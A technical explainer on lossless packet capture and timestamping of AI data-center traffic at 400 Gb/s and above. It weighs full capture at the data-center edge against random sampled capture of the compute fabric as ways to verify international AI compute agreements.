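# Lossless capture and precise timestamping of AI cluster traffic at 400 Gb/s and above

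## The parts of a capture system and the speeds they face

Packet capture records the data that crosses a network link, usually with the time each packet passed. Engineers use it to find faults, and stock exchanges use it to keep the timestamped records that financial regulators require. AI governance researchers now propose recording the traffic between chips in an AI data center to check what the chips are computing. The links between the chips run at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) or more in each direction, which makes it hard to capture every packet and to timestamp the record precisely enough to compare it with one from elsewhere in the building.

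### Why a verifier would record this traffic

The idea comes from work on international agreements about AI. A state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same, because one-sided restraint could leave it behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and divides the checking into two jobs. The first is to confirm that the computing a party has declared is what the party says it is. The second is to confirm that the party is not also doing undeclared large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months.

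The prover runs the data center and makes the declarations, and the verifier checks them. Neither trusts the other, because the prover has model weights and data to keep secret and the verifier has to assume that the prover may cheat. Baker and colleagues list six sets of tools that could help the verifier, from security features inside the chips to power meters, whistleblower programs and national intelligence. They include network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, partly because a verifier could add some versions of them to existing data centers. But they still list the taps as an open engineering problem, because somebody has to design suitable ones or show that existing products will do.

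The easiest place for a tap is the edge of the data center, where traffic enters and leaves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would timestamp all traffic there and reduce it to hashes, short digital fingerprints of the data. This could expose the results of secret work as they leave, but not the work itself. To record the work, the verifier has to tap the compute fabric, the network that connects the accelerators (the chips, mostly GPUs, that do the heavy arithmetic).

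In the research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026, Cankaya argues that capturing fabric traffic can effectively rule out any secret workload that needs the tapped links to run. This can require capturing far more data than at the edge of the data center. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs serving users' requests sends about 0.77 Gb/s across that edge. The links that join such a unit to others for training could carry 204,800 Gb/s.

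Optical taps also can't reach part of the fabric. Inside a rack, accelerators often communicate over copper, and no passive device can split a copper signal. Optical taps are most practical on the links between racks and between larger units, and they can only expose work that sends traffic over those links. Google's pods of TPUs (its own accelerators) can exceed 9,000 chips, so a whole frontier training run could finish without sending anything over a link between pods.

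### What accelerators send one another

In data-parallel training, each accelerator (or group of accelerators) holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the training examples. At each step, the accelerators compute a separate gradient for each copy from its share of the examples. The gradient contains one number per model parameter, indicating how to adjust that parameter. The accelerators combine these gradients before updating any parameters so that the copies stay identical.

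Sivakolundu (2025), in *Cisco Silicon One & Ultra Ethernet for AI Infrastructure*, describes the result as a cycle in which the GPUs compute, send out their results, then wait until all of them have finished, and the slowest path through the network sets the pace. A capture system must therefore record traffic that arrives in bursts, which can fill the link completely.

A communication step in which a whole group of accelerators exchange or combine data is a collective. The main collectives differ in who sends what to whom:

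- In a reduce-scatter, every accelerator starts with a full-length list. The group adds the lists together, and each accelerator ends up with one section of the sum.
- In an all-gather, every accelerator starts with one section and passes it on to all the others, so each ends up with the complete list.
- An all-reduce leaves every accelerator with the complete sum. A ring all-reduce does this with a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather.
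- In an all-to-all, every accelerator sends a different piece of data to each of the others. Nothing is added up.

In a ring all-reduce, each accelerator sends only to the next one in the ring and receives only from the previous one. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) gives an example with three GPUs, each of which splits its gradient into three chunks, a, b and c. GPU 0 sends its chunk a to GPU 1, which adds its own a and sends the partial sum to GPU 2. GPU 2 adds its own a and then holds the total for a. Chunks b and c travel around the ring at the same time from different starting points, so after two steps GPU 0 holds the total for b and GPU 1 the total for c. In two more steps, the GPUs pass these totals around the ring until each GPU has all three.

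With *k* accelerators, each half of the operation takes *k* − 1 steps, and each step moves 1/*k* of the gradient. Every accelerator therefore sends 2(*k* − 1)/*k* times the size of the gradient, which is just under twice its size for a large group. With a 10-gigabyte gradient and 64 accelerators, each accelerator sends about 19.7 gigabytes, which takes 0.39 seconds at full speed over a single 400 Gb/s link. A capture device on the link must handle a burst of that length at every training step.

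*Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes version 2.19.1 of NVIDIA's widely used library for collectives. The library can arrange GPUs in trees as well as rings, and it builds an all-to-all from grouped individual sends and receives. It also splits every collective into several parallel channels, which can leave a server through different network cards. One all-reduce may therefore be spread over several cables. To see all of it, a verifier needs several capture points (each a tapped link and the device that records it) with comparable timestamps.

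### From the fiber to the disk

Suppose one accelerator sends 4,096 bytes of gradient to another. On an Ethernet fabric, the data usually travels by RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. The network card adds headers to the data to make a frame, the unit in which Ethernet carries data, and sends it down the fiber as light.

On the way, the light passes through a passive tap, an optical splitter with no power supply or electronics that sends a fixed share of the light to the capture device. If that share is too large, the receiver on the live link gets too little light. Cankaya considers ratios of 90/10 and 95/5, with the larger share staying on the live link, and warns that even the half-decibel loss from a 90/10 split would measurably raise the failure rate across a large fleet of links. From a typical 400 Gb/s transmitter, a 90/10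 tap delivers only −10 to −7 dBm (0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts) to the capture device.

The optical receiver turns this faint light back into an electrical signal. Each pulse has one of four brightness levels and carries two bits, so the receiver has to distinguish levels that are close together. Cankaya cites a laboratory receiver that works down to −9.7 dBm at the pulse rate of 400 Gb/s links, which is just about enough. Optics for 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) use double that pulse rate. The best published figure Cankaya found at that rate is −4.8 dBm, so the monitored light would probably need amplification. Cankaya does not expect passive splitting to be viable on multimode fiber, a cheaper type common on short links.

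A 400 Gb/s link consists of several slower lanes side by side. The common DR4 type uses four fibers in each direction, so the tap needs a splitter on each fiber. The capture device aligns the lanes using markers that the transmitter inserted, merges them into one stream, and runs error correction. The code on these links adds 30 check symbols to every 514 data symbols and can repair up to 15 wrong symbols in a block. If a block has more than 15, the capture device loses every frame with any part in that block. This is the earliest point at which frames go missing from a record. The link's intended receiver gets at least nine times as much light as the capture device and may have received the same frames intact.

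The next stage is the media access controller (MAC), which finds where each frame starts and stops and verifies the four-byte checksum at its end. Ordinary network cards silently discard a frame that fails this check. A capture card should keep the frame and flag it, or at least count it.

The device reads its clock and attaches the time to the frame close to the MAC. After that point, the frame waits in queues for varying lengths of time, so a timestamp that software adds later reflects delays in those queues as well as in the network.

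The stamped frame enters the burst buffer, memory on the capture device that holds frames when they arrive faster than the device can pass them on. The frame then crosses the PCIe bus, which connects a card to its host server and can be slower than the incoming traffic. It waits in a queue in the server's main memory until software writes it to disk. Some designs keep only a hash of each frame instead of the frame itself.

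From the buffer onward, frames are lost only when the next stage cannot empty the memory as fast as the link fills it. A full burst buffer drops whatever arrives next, and so does a full queue in the server. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, gives an example in *Network Traffic Hashing*, its lab notebook on hashing traffic at 400 Gb/s. When the firm spread the work of hashing small frames over more threads than its processor had physical cores, the threads slowed one another down, the queues overflowed, and the card dropped packets. A slow disk causes the same problem one step later, when main memory fills up.

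These overflow losses are easy to count because the card can tally each frame it drops, even though it has no information about the frame's contents. Losses from weak light are harder to count, because when error correction cannot repair a block, there is no reliable way to tell how many frames were in it.

### Two directions, and no way to pause the sender

An Ethernet link is full duplex, meaning that it carries traffic both ways at once at full speed. Each direction has its own fiber, or its own set of fibers, and a splitter on each yields a separate stream. A single 400 Gb/s link therefore needs 800 Gb/s of capture. (Some links, such as those in Google's newer TPU pods, send both directions through one fiber, which makes them particularly unfriendly to passive taps.)

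In a ring all-reduce, each accelerator sends a chunk to its successor while receiving another from its predecessor, so both directions of its link can be full for as long as the operation lasts. A card with one 400 Gb/s port can record only half of this traffic. If the verifier uses two cards with separate clocks, even capturing a single cable requires keeping those clocks in agreement.

The capture device also lacks the main defense that other network equipment has against overload. Sivakolundu describes RoCE networks as controlling congestion through pauses and timeouts. A switch or network card whose buffer is filling up signals the sender to pause. If a frame is still lost, the sender resends it and everything after it. A device behind a passive tap cannot request a pause or a retransmission, because it has no transmitter on the link. The prover may see this as an advantage, since the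 device cannot disturb the traffic, but any frame the device drops is gone unless the real receiver also lost it and the sender resends it. Retransmission also means that even a complete capture will contain some frames twice, and the verifier has to recognize the repeats.

### Link speeds and frame rates in late 2026

Tu (2026), in *Foxconn subsidiary broadens AI interconnect role as 1.6T enters deployment*, described 800 Gb/s as mainstream in AI clusters in September and 400 Gb/s as still common in general cloud and enterprise data centers. The article also described a decisive move toward 1.6 Tb/s as under way. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) reports that sales of Ethernet equipment for AI back-end networks (the compute fabric) more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026. The headline of DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠*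 (2026) reports shipments of more than a million 1.6 Tb/s switch ports.

That million may not all be used as single 1.6 Tb/s Ethernet connections, because a port with 1.6 Tb/s of capacity has eight lanes, which the operator can split into several slower links (Kerner, 2026, *The race to 1.6T*). The IEEE standard for 1.6 Tb/s Ethernet was still in balloting in September. A verifier tapping a current AI cluster should therefore expect 800 Gb/s links most often, and 1.6 Tb/s links in growing numbers. Hardware for recording these links lags behind. Amodo Design chose 400 Gb/s for its prototype because off-the-shelf parts existed at that speed, and found 1.6 Tb/s difficult for lack of available hardware.

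The difficulty of capturing traffic at a given speed depends heavily on frame size. The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes long but takes up 84 bytes on the wire, because an 8-byte preamble comes before it and a gap equivalent to 12 bytes follows it. A 400 Gb/s link delivers those 84 bytes, or 672 bits, in 1.68 nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second). If such frames come back to back, 595 million arrive every second. A processor core running at 3.8 GHz, the speed listed for Amodo Design's test server, completes about six clock cycles between one frame and the next.

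A RoCE frame with 4,096 bytes of gradient is much kinder. Its headers and checksums add 62 bytes, and the preamble and gap another 20, for a total of 4,178 bytes. One of these takes about 84 ns at 400 Gb/s, so the capture device has to handle only 12 million a second. Each doubling of the link speed halves the time per frame:

| Frame | Bytes on the wire | 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s | 1.6 Tb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
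| Smallest (64 bytes) | 84 | 1.68 ns (595 million/s) | 0.84 ns (1.19 billion/s) | 0.42 ns (2.38 billion/s) |
| 1,500-byte payload | 1,538 | 30.8 ns (32.5 million/s) | 15.4 ns (65 million/s) | 7.7 ns (130 million/s) |
| RoCE, 4,096-byte payload | 4,178 | 83.6 ns (12 million/s) | 41.8 ns (23.9 million/s) | 20.9 ns (47.9 million/s) |
| 9,000-byte payload | 9,038 | 181 ns (5.5 million/s) | 90.4 ns (11.1 million/s) | 45.2 ns (22.1 million/s) |

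All of these figures are for one direction. Recording both doubles the number of frames per second.

Training traffic should sit mostly in the lower half of the table. NVIDIA's library passes data to the network card through 512 KiB buffers, as Hu and colleagues explain, and a full buffer fills 128 frames of 4,096 bytes each. But the traffic always includes some small frames, such as RoCE acknowledgements, which are about 66 bytes long, barely above the minimum. A prover who wanted a gap in the record could also send a flood of tiny frames to try to overload the capture device. A device that keeps up with 12 million frames a second may therefore be fast enough for an honest prover's traffic but not for a dishonest prover's.

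### Resolution, accuracy and clock offset

"Timestamp precision" can refer to three quantities, and a device can be excellent on one and poor on another. Timestamp resolution is the smallest step a timestamp can express. Timestamp accuracy is how far the timestamp is from the true time the frame passed the reference point. Clock offset is the difference between the clocks of two capture points at one instant.

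Suppose there are two capture points, A and B, with 30 meters of fiber between them, which light crosses in about 150 ns. Both devices write timestamps in steps of 1 ns, which is their resolution. But A's clock is 300 ns ahead of true time and B's is 100 ns behind. These are the clocks' errors, and the offset between the two clocks is 400 ns.

Now a frame passes A at a true time of 1,000 ns and reaches B at 1,150 ns. A stamps it 1,300 ns and B stamps it 1,050 ns, so by the timestamps, the frame reached B 250 ns before it passed A. Finer resolution would not help, because it would only add decimal places to the same impossible result.

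If both clocks were exactly 300 ns ahead, each timestamp would be as wrong as A's was before, but the offset between them would be zero and the 150 ns journey would be measured correctly. Likewise, a device whose clock is wrong by a constant amount still correctly measures the gap between two frames on its own link. Absolute accuracy matters when the verifier compares the record with something outside it, such as the prover's log of when a training step began.

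Timestamp resolution becomes a limit at the highest speeds. On a 1.6 Tb/s link, the smallest frames can arrive every 0.42 ns, so a clock that counts in whole nanoseconds gives two or three consecutive frames the same timestamp. Their order can then be recovered only if the device stores them in the order they arrived.

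## The case for recording every frame

Some researchers think the verifier has to record everything. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states the principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". Rechecking all of the prover's work would take about as much computing as the original work, so the verifier checks only a few pieces. It picks them from a complete record once the prover can no longer change that record.

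In the June 2026 version of their paper, Cankaya and colleagues calculate how likely random checks are to catch false records. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* records at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, regardless of the total traffic. But the formula only covers recorded traffic, and no number of checks will find a frame that was never recorded. A prover who can predict gaps in the record, or cause them with a flood of tiny frames, can run undeclared work during those gaps.

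Cankaya also doubts that coarse totals, such as the number of operations spent on training, would be enough. They show little about which model ran or what it was used for, so Cankaya wants evidence that identifies each workload.

### A gateway at the edge of the data center

The most detailed scheme of this kind relies on the edge device mentioned earlier, which Cankaya and colleagues described in April 2026 and call a "Secure Gateway Device". Traffic usually arrives encrypted, and a server near the entrance decrypts it. The device sits just behind that server, before the network that distributes requests to the accelerators, so it receives the data unencrypted. Guards and physical monitoring must ensure that the accelerators have no other connection to the outside.

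When a model's reply leaves the data center, the device does four things:

1. It overwrites header fields that the sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, because the prover could hide a message in them. The new values are random. Each party commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.
2. It holds the frames briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between frames could also carry a message.
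3. It hashes the payloads, meaning the contents without the headers. One hash covers an agreed number of frames.
4. It sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier over a separate fiber.

Leaving out the headers makes the hashes reproducible, because operators rarely keep headers for long and changing a single bit of the input completely changes the hash.

Neither the prover nor the verifier has to trust the other's chips. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and this processor might leak the prover's secrets, so a passive splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover still has the original data and can recompute each hash to check it. The processor could also signal through delays or changes in the light, so the hashes pass through a stage that the prover controls, which resends them with new timing.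 Because that stage could alter the hashes, a second splitter lets the verifier's processor confirm that they came out unchanged.

Both parties, rather than the device, timestamp the hashes when they receive them, at practically the same moment. Cankaya explains in the MIRI overview that the prover cannot verify the last digits of a timestamp, so a dishonest device could use them to smuggle out data.

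Full capture at the edge needs a complete record of frames but not very precise timestamps. Each timestamp records when a hash arrived, after the device has deliberately removed the original spacing of the frames. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a 10-millisecond buffer, and a clock accurate to a nanosecond would add very little to such a record.

The parties also have to agree on how many frames go into each hash. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that sends out 200 million tokens (the word fragments a language model produces) per second, each in its own frame. With one hash per frame, the verifier would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes a year. One hash per month would take almost no storage, but the verifier would have to rerun a month of work to check it.

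Hashing very small groups of frames also weakens the prover's privacy. If a hash covers one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier can hash every possible message and find the one that matches. By one estimate, a single chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could recover almost 7 tokens of ordinary text from a hash within a month. Hashing 100 frames together removes the problem, but a single lost frame then invalidates the hash for the whole group.

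### How a challenge works

Suppose each hash covers 150 frames and each frame carries one token. The model answers one prompt with 120 tokens and the next with 70. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the prover notes this in a table.

Months later, the verifier picks that hash. The prover looks it up and sends both prompts, both answers and the settings of the original run to a sealed evaluation facility. The facility reruns the model, rebuilds the 150 frames and hashes them. If the new hash matches, the verifier accepts that the cluster did the declared work. After enough successful challenges, the verifier can conclude that the declared work left too little of the cluster's capacity for a large hidden job.

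In the MIRI overview, a challenge can go wrong in three ways:

- The prover cannot supply the data, or the data does not match the hash. The prover has then failed the challenge outright.
- The data matches, but rerunning the computation gives a different output. The declaration may be false or the equipment faulty, and the parties investigate.
- The evaluation computers, which come from the prover, the verifier and a third party, disagree with one another. The facility then releases nothing, and the parties investigate this too.

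An honest prover should also want lossless capture. If the device misses a frame and hashes the rest, the prover's complete copy will not match the device's hash. Cankaya concedes that a mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or a cosmic ray. If mismatches are common, a cheating prover can pass off a real violation as another malfunction.

The prover has to keep all the hashed data. For the same 100,000-GPU cluster, Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at 1,260 petabytes a year, or about €22.5 million in hard drives, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. They consider the estimate pessimistic because it assumes very wasteful formatting.

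A complete record still leaves the prover a way to cheat. Rerunning a model doesn't always give exactly the same output, so the facility may have to tolerate small deviations, and the prover can hide data in them. One estimate is that the prover could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days, even though every frame of the leak would be in the record. This problem should shrink as AI companies make their models' computations exactly repeatable.

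The gateway has also not been built. Other groups have built devices that rewrite headers at 100 Gb/s, but the paper's Python simulation of header rewriting ran at about 0.04 Gb/s.

### What a tap must guarantee

Cankaya's research note on network taps has the fullest list of requirements. All traffic into and out of a server must pass at least one tap. The tap must copy it accurately, then timestamp, hash and sign it "with no omission, duplication, or forgery". The signed hashes must reach the verifier without anyone dropping, reordering or altering them. The tap's logic should be simple enough for both sides to inspect.

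In the note, the tap writes and signs the timestamps, but in the later MIRI overview it sends none, for the reason given above. The change makes little difference at the edge. It would matter much more inside the compute fabric, because a time of receipt includes any delays on the hash's way out.

Baker and colleagues want the same kind of trustworthiness, through simple, open designs that both sides have vetted. The prover would scan the devices and take some apart, and the verifier would rely on enclosures that reveal tampering. However, their taps log only a random sample of the traffic, so their report supports secure taps but not recording every frame.

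### The precedent from stock exchanges

Advocates of full capture often point to finance. Cankaya argues that regulators require complete, timestamped records because traders sometimes try to hide what they are doing, and that exchanges produce these records with FPGA devices (chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure). The main example is the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 such devices in Frankfurt to tap, timestamp and capture its network traffic. That number comes from a case study by Arista, which sells the devices.

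So at least one large exchange captures its traffic this way. The claim that regulators require it is weaker. A draft of the EU's clock rule, *RTS 25* (2015), requires trading venues and their members to synchronize the clocks with which they record "any reportable event". A UK provision for some members of trading venues, *Synchronisation of business clocks*, uses the same phrase. Reportable events are things like orders and trades, which a firm can timestamp in its own software without capturing any frames. Full capture may be a good way to prove that the timestamps are right, but these clock rules don't require it.

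They also ask for much less precision than the hardware can deliver. According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, venues that handle an order in under a millisecond had to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time and record in steps of one microsecond or finer. For slower venues, both limits were one millisecond. (A new EU regulation replaced this rule in March 2026, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*. The older figures applied when Arista published its case study in 2020.)

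A full 400 Gb/s link carries about 1,200 RoCE frames, each with 4,096 bytes of data, in 100 microseconds. A clock that met the rule for fast venues could therefore be useless for working out which of two frames on different links came first, though it would be more than accurate enough for the gateway's hashes.

The trust relationships also differ, because an exchange installs the devices on its own network to watch other people's trades, while a verifier would install them in a building owned by the party under suspicion.

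The MIRI overview mentions a closer precedent for keeping every packet, a US government memorandum that required federal civilian agencies at its highest logging level to retain full packet captures for 72 hours. In May 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the memorandum in favor of a policy that sets priorities by risk.

### The limits of full capture

The biggest objection to recording every frame is that its advocates propose it for only part of the data center. In the research note, Cankaya supports full capture at the edge, finds it plausible for storage traffic, and calls it infeasible for the compute fabric.

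The case for recording at the edge depends on an estimate that little traffic crosses it. Cankaya considers a unit of 256 GPUs in 32 servers and assumes that 26 of the servers generate text at the speed the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has reported for its own, for a total of 385,000 tokens per second. Each token travels in a wrapper of about 250 bytes, which gives the 0.77 Gb/s mentioned earlier. A data center with 200,000 GPUs has just under 800 such units and would send out about 600 Gb/s, which two 400 Gb/s links could carry.

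Cankaya calls this estimate a minimum because other traffic also crosses the edge, and there was no concrete data on how much. But even at 100 times the traffic, the verifier would need about 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers, which would cost $885,000, or about 0.01% of the price of a $9.3 billion data center.

Storage traffic, such as training data and saved copies of a model, is heavier and comes in bursts. A second copy of it all would need at least as much storage as the data center already has. Cankaya therefore suggests that the taps keep only hashes and timestamps, while the prover stores the data, perhaps just until the verifier has screened it. To keep the cost below 1% of that of the monitored hardware, several units would share hashing equipment sized for about twice the average load, so the prover would have to avoid filling all the storage links at once.

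On the compute fabric, one 256-GPU unit could exchange 204,800 Gb/s with other units, or 25.6 terabytes per second. At full load, that is about 2,200 petabytes a day, more than the 100,000-GPU cluster in the earlier example would send across its edge in a year. Storing one day's traffic at the same disk prices would cost almost €40 million, while the unit itself costs about $12 million. Real links are idle part of the time, but no plausible amount of idle time would make up that difference.

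Hashing would spare the verifier most of this storage, but the prover must still be able to produce the original data, either by storing it or by recomputing it when challenged. Recomputed data must be identical to the original, bit for bit, for the hash to match. Cankaya thinks this may be possible if the prover logs enough detail about each run, but calls the idea speculative.

Even with perfect recomputation, the hashing hardware would still cost money. Cankaya's estimate for the edge is based on one $5,000 FPGA per 400 Gb/s. At that rate, the links of a single unit would need 512 FPGAs, costing about $2.6 million. That is more than a fifth of the unit's price, while Cankaya's target for the whole tap system is under 5%, ideally under 1%.

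## The case for recording random samples in full

Recording everything on the compute fabric costs too much, so Cankaya's research note proposes recording small random parts of it. The verifier would tap every link but record only one at a time, capturing all its traffic for a short period. A prover who never knows which link the verifier is recording can't safely hide a job on any of them.

### Choosing a link at random

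The design puts a passive splitter on every link that leaves a unit of 256 GPUs. Fibers run from the splitters to an optical selector, a switch that passes light from one of its many inputs to a single output. The selector connects one randomly chosen link to an FPGA, which timestamps and hashes all the traffic it receives. After a while, the selector moves to another link.

Cankaya assumes eight switches for traffic to other units, each with 64 ports at 400 Gb/s. Together, these 512 ports can carry 204.8 Tb/s. A 0.01% sample averages about 20 Gb/s, which one FPGA should handle. Cankaya then counts only 256 links to tap. The two counts are consistent if half of the ports face the GPUs inside the unit, so that 256 links leave it and each carries 400 Gb/s in each direction.

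Cankaya estimates that a selector with 256 inputs would cost $10,000 to $15,000, extrapolating from a retail price of about $5,000 for one with 64. The FPGA adds $5,000. With amplification and small parts, the total comes to about $25,000, or 0.2% of the price of a $12 million unit. The estimate covers parts only, without the guards and enclosures that stop the prover from routing traffic around the taps. It also assumes single-mode fiber. Replacing multimode transceivers in an existing data center would add about 1% of the data center's total cost.

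The estimate may also include too few selectors. A DR4 link uses four fibers in each direction, so four selectors would have to switch together to record even the outgoing direction. Outgoing traffic is enough if every unit has taps, because each transfer between units has to leave one of them. The extra selectors would raise the total to as much as $70,000, or 0.6% of the unit's price. Cankaya lists links with several fibers among the unsolved problems.

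Supply is a bigger obstacle than price. Cankaya estimates that worldwide deployment could require about 390,600 selectors, while manufacturers made around 10,000 optical circuit switches in 2023 and may make just over 50,000 a year by 2029. Cankaya argues that production is low mainly because demand is low, and that a treaty could phase in these taps over several years.

### Why a few samples might be enough

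Accelerators mostly send one another tensors, large arrays of numbers such as gradients and activations (the intermediate results that one layer of a model passes to the next). A single gradient tensor depends on at least one whole batch of training examples, and two different jobs will practically never produce the same one. If a captured tensor matches what the declared job should have sent at that moment, the verifier has strong evidence that the link was carrying that job.

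For this check, the prover labels each transfer with its job, tensor type, layer and training step. The verifier then issues a challenge, much as in the scheme for the edge of the data center. A sealed facility loads a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model), reruns the declared training up to the labeled step and compares the result with the captured tensor. A prover running an undeclared job would have to leave its transfers unlabeled or give them false labels, which the rerun would expose.

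The argument also depends on what kind of cheater the verifier expects. In the MIRI overview, Cankaya borrows the term "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for a party that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. The verifier can deter such a party by making the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught larger than the expected gain. The verifier needs to catch only one transfer from an undeclared job to reveal it.

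### The chance of catching an undeclared job

If an undeclared job sends *N* transfers over tapped links and each has a chance *s* of being recorded, the chance of recording at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, as with random checks of a complete record. The chance of recording none shrinks exponentially as the job runs longer and *N* grows. At a sampling rate of 0.01%, a job has a 95% chance of appearing in the record after about 30,000 transfers.

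Suppose an undeclared job runs across several units. In one unit it uses eight of the outgoing links and sends one transfer over each every ten seconds, or 2,880 an hour. The chance that this unit's taps record at least one transfer is:

| Share of transfers recorded | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 week | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.3% | 6.7% | 38% | 87% |
| 0.001% | 2.8% | 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
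| 0.01% | 25% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the job used all 256 links, a 0.01% sample would have a 99.99% chance of including some of its traffic within the first hour. An undeclared job that ran on thousands of chips for months would therefore almost certainly appear in the record, provided it sent any data between units.

The formula assumes that the verifier's chance of recording one transfer doesn't depend on which others it has recorded. This is roughly true if the selector picks links and times at random and stays on each link for less than the ten seconds between transfers. If the selector stayed on each link for an hour, the verifier could still record 0.01% of the traffic, but in runs of 360 transfers from the same link. The eight-link job occupies 192 link-hours in a day, so the chance of catching it in that time would fall from 99.9% to 1.9%.

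The assumption also fails if the prover can find out which link the selector is on. The prover receives a copy of every hash that leaves the tap, and could recognize the link from the hashes and move undeclared traffic to the other 255. The tap therefore has to hold its hashes until the selector has moved on. Cankaya already proposes sending hashes in batches at fixed intervals, but for a different reason: to keep a dishonest tap from signaling through their timing.

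### Moving from one link to the next

Each move interrupts the recording while the selector redirects the light and the receiver locks onto the new signal. To lock on, the receiver has to adjust to the signal's strength, recover its timing and realign its lanes. Most published figures for how long this takes come from research on using optical switches to connect accelerators, and they vary widely.

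For the switch alone, *SHORTCUT* (2025) lists 7 microseconds for a 128-port prototype. *RADICAL* (George, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 334 microseconds for a small switch on a chip. *Opus* (Ding, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) reports about 25 milliseconds for its switch and under 10 milliseconds for the fastest comparable ones.

The receiver can take much longer. Ding and colleagues found that the optical link came back within about 200 milliseconds, but the network card's firmware then added about 6 seconds. The testbed in *MixNet* (2025) also took several seconds to recover. A transceiver vendor told the researchers that the delay was not a fundamental limit, because manufacturers hadn't optimized current modules for fast switching. According to *ACOS* (2026), researchers have demonstrated locking within microseconds, but not in new transceiver hardware.

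None of these figures is for a receiver that only listens to a 400 Gb/s link. Such a receiver should avoid most of the 6 seconds because it doesn't have to negotiate with the other end or restart a network interface.

Even the slow figures would leave enough time for a 0.01% sample. Averaging 20 Gb/s from a 400 Gb/s link means listening about 5% of the time. The selector would therefore have to listen for only a third of a second per stop if each move takes 6.2 seconds, or 12 milliseconds if each move takes 225 milliseconds. However, stops this short would catch only fragments of a long transfer. The 10-gigabyte gradient exchange described earlier keeps a link busy for 0.39 seconds, so the selector would have to stay longer than that to record it whole. Otherwise the prover would have to repeat the labels throughout each transfer so that the verifier could identify a fragment.

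### Recording at full speed from weak light

The 20 Gb/s is only an average. While the selector is on a link, traffic can arrive at the full 400 Gb/s, and the capture device has to record all of it. Hashing at full speed shouldn't be a problem, since Cankaya estimates that hashing and reading headers at 400 Gb/s would take less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA. If the verifier wants to keep the tensors themselves, the device also needs a large enough burst buffer.

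Storing the samples would be expensive. At full load, 20 Gb/s is about 221 terabytes a day per unit. At the disk prices Cankaya and colleagues used for the edge of the data center, keeping a year of samples would cost about €1.4 million, more than a tenth of the unit's price and far more than the $25,000 for the taps. The verifier would have to delete most samples soon after checking them, or take fewer.

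The selector also dims a signal that is already weak. Cankaya calculates that with a 90/10 splitter, before any loss in the selector, the light reaching the monitoring side is between 0.3 decibels too weak and 2.7 decibels stronger than necessary, depending on the transmitter. The switch that George and colleagues built lost 3.2 to 6.8 decibels. Cankaya's selector is a different product and may lose less, but a 3-decibel loss would exceed even the best-case margin. The most practical fix is probably an avalanche photodiode, a detector that provides a gain of 5 to 8 decibels, according to Cankaya. Manufacturers already use such detectors in long-range 400 Gb/s transceivers.

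### Rerunning the declared work

The checks could take a lot of computing. The gradient at any training step depends on the model's weights at that step, which depend on every earlier step. If the prover saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the verifier has to rerun about 50 steps on average to reach the captured one. If each step takes ten seconds, one check uses as much computing as the entire job does in about eight minutes. According to Cankaya's table in the MIRI overview, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching undeclared work that makes up 1% of the samples. Those 300 checks would use as much computing as the entire job does in about 42 hours, though more frequent checkpoints would reduce this.

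Reruns may also fail to reproduce a tensor bit for bit. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, argued that exact reruns require every library, compiler setting and data pipeline to behave identically.

Cankaya replied that exact repetition is already the norm for inference, meaning the use of a finished model. In Cankaya's tests, results truly varied only when processors updated the same number in no fixed order. Otherwise, the prover only has to log details such as the hardware model, the software versions and how many requests were processed together.

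The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training. Cankaya, replying to someone else, called the two "different beasts" and suggested starting with inference. This leaves the case for random sampling incomplete, because gradient exchanges during training make up much of the traffic on the links between units.

In the research note, Cankaya suggests getting around the problem by keeping the sampled tensors instead of their hashes. A hash either matches or doesn't, but the verifier can compare two tensors number by number and accept small rounding differences. An unrelated job's gradient would still look completely different. But the stored tensors contain the prover's secrets, so they could never leave the sealed facility.

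Other researchers have proposed ways to make the checks exact. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the company that trained the model gives an auditor its random numbers and a log of how its hardware rounded results, so the auditor can repeat the training. *Zero Knowledge Verification Frontier AI Training* combines network observations with zero-knowledge proofs at randomly chosen points in training. These proofs show that a computation was correct without revealing its data.

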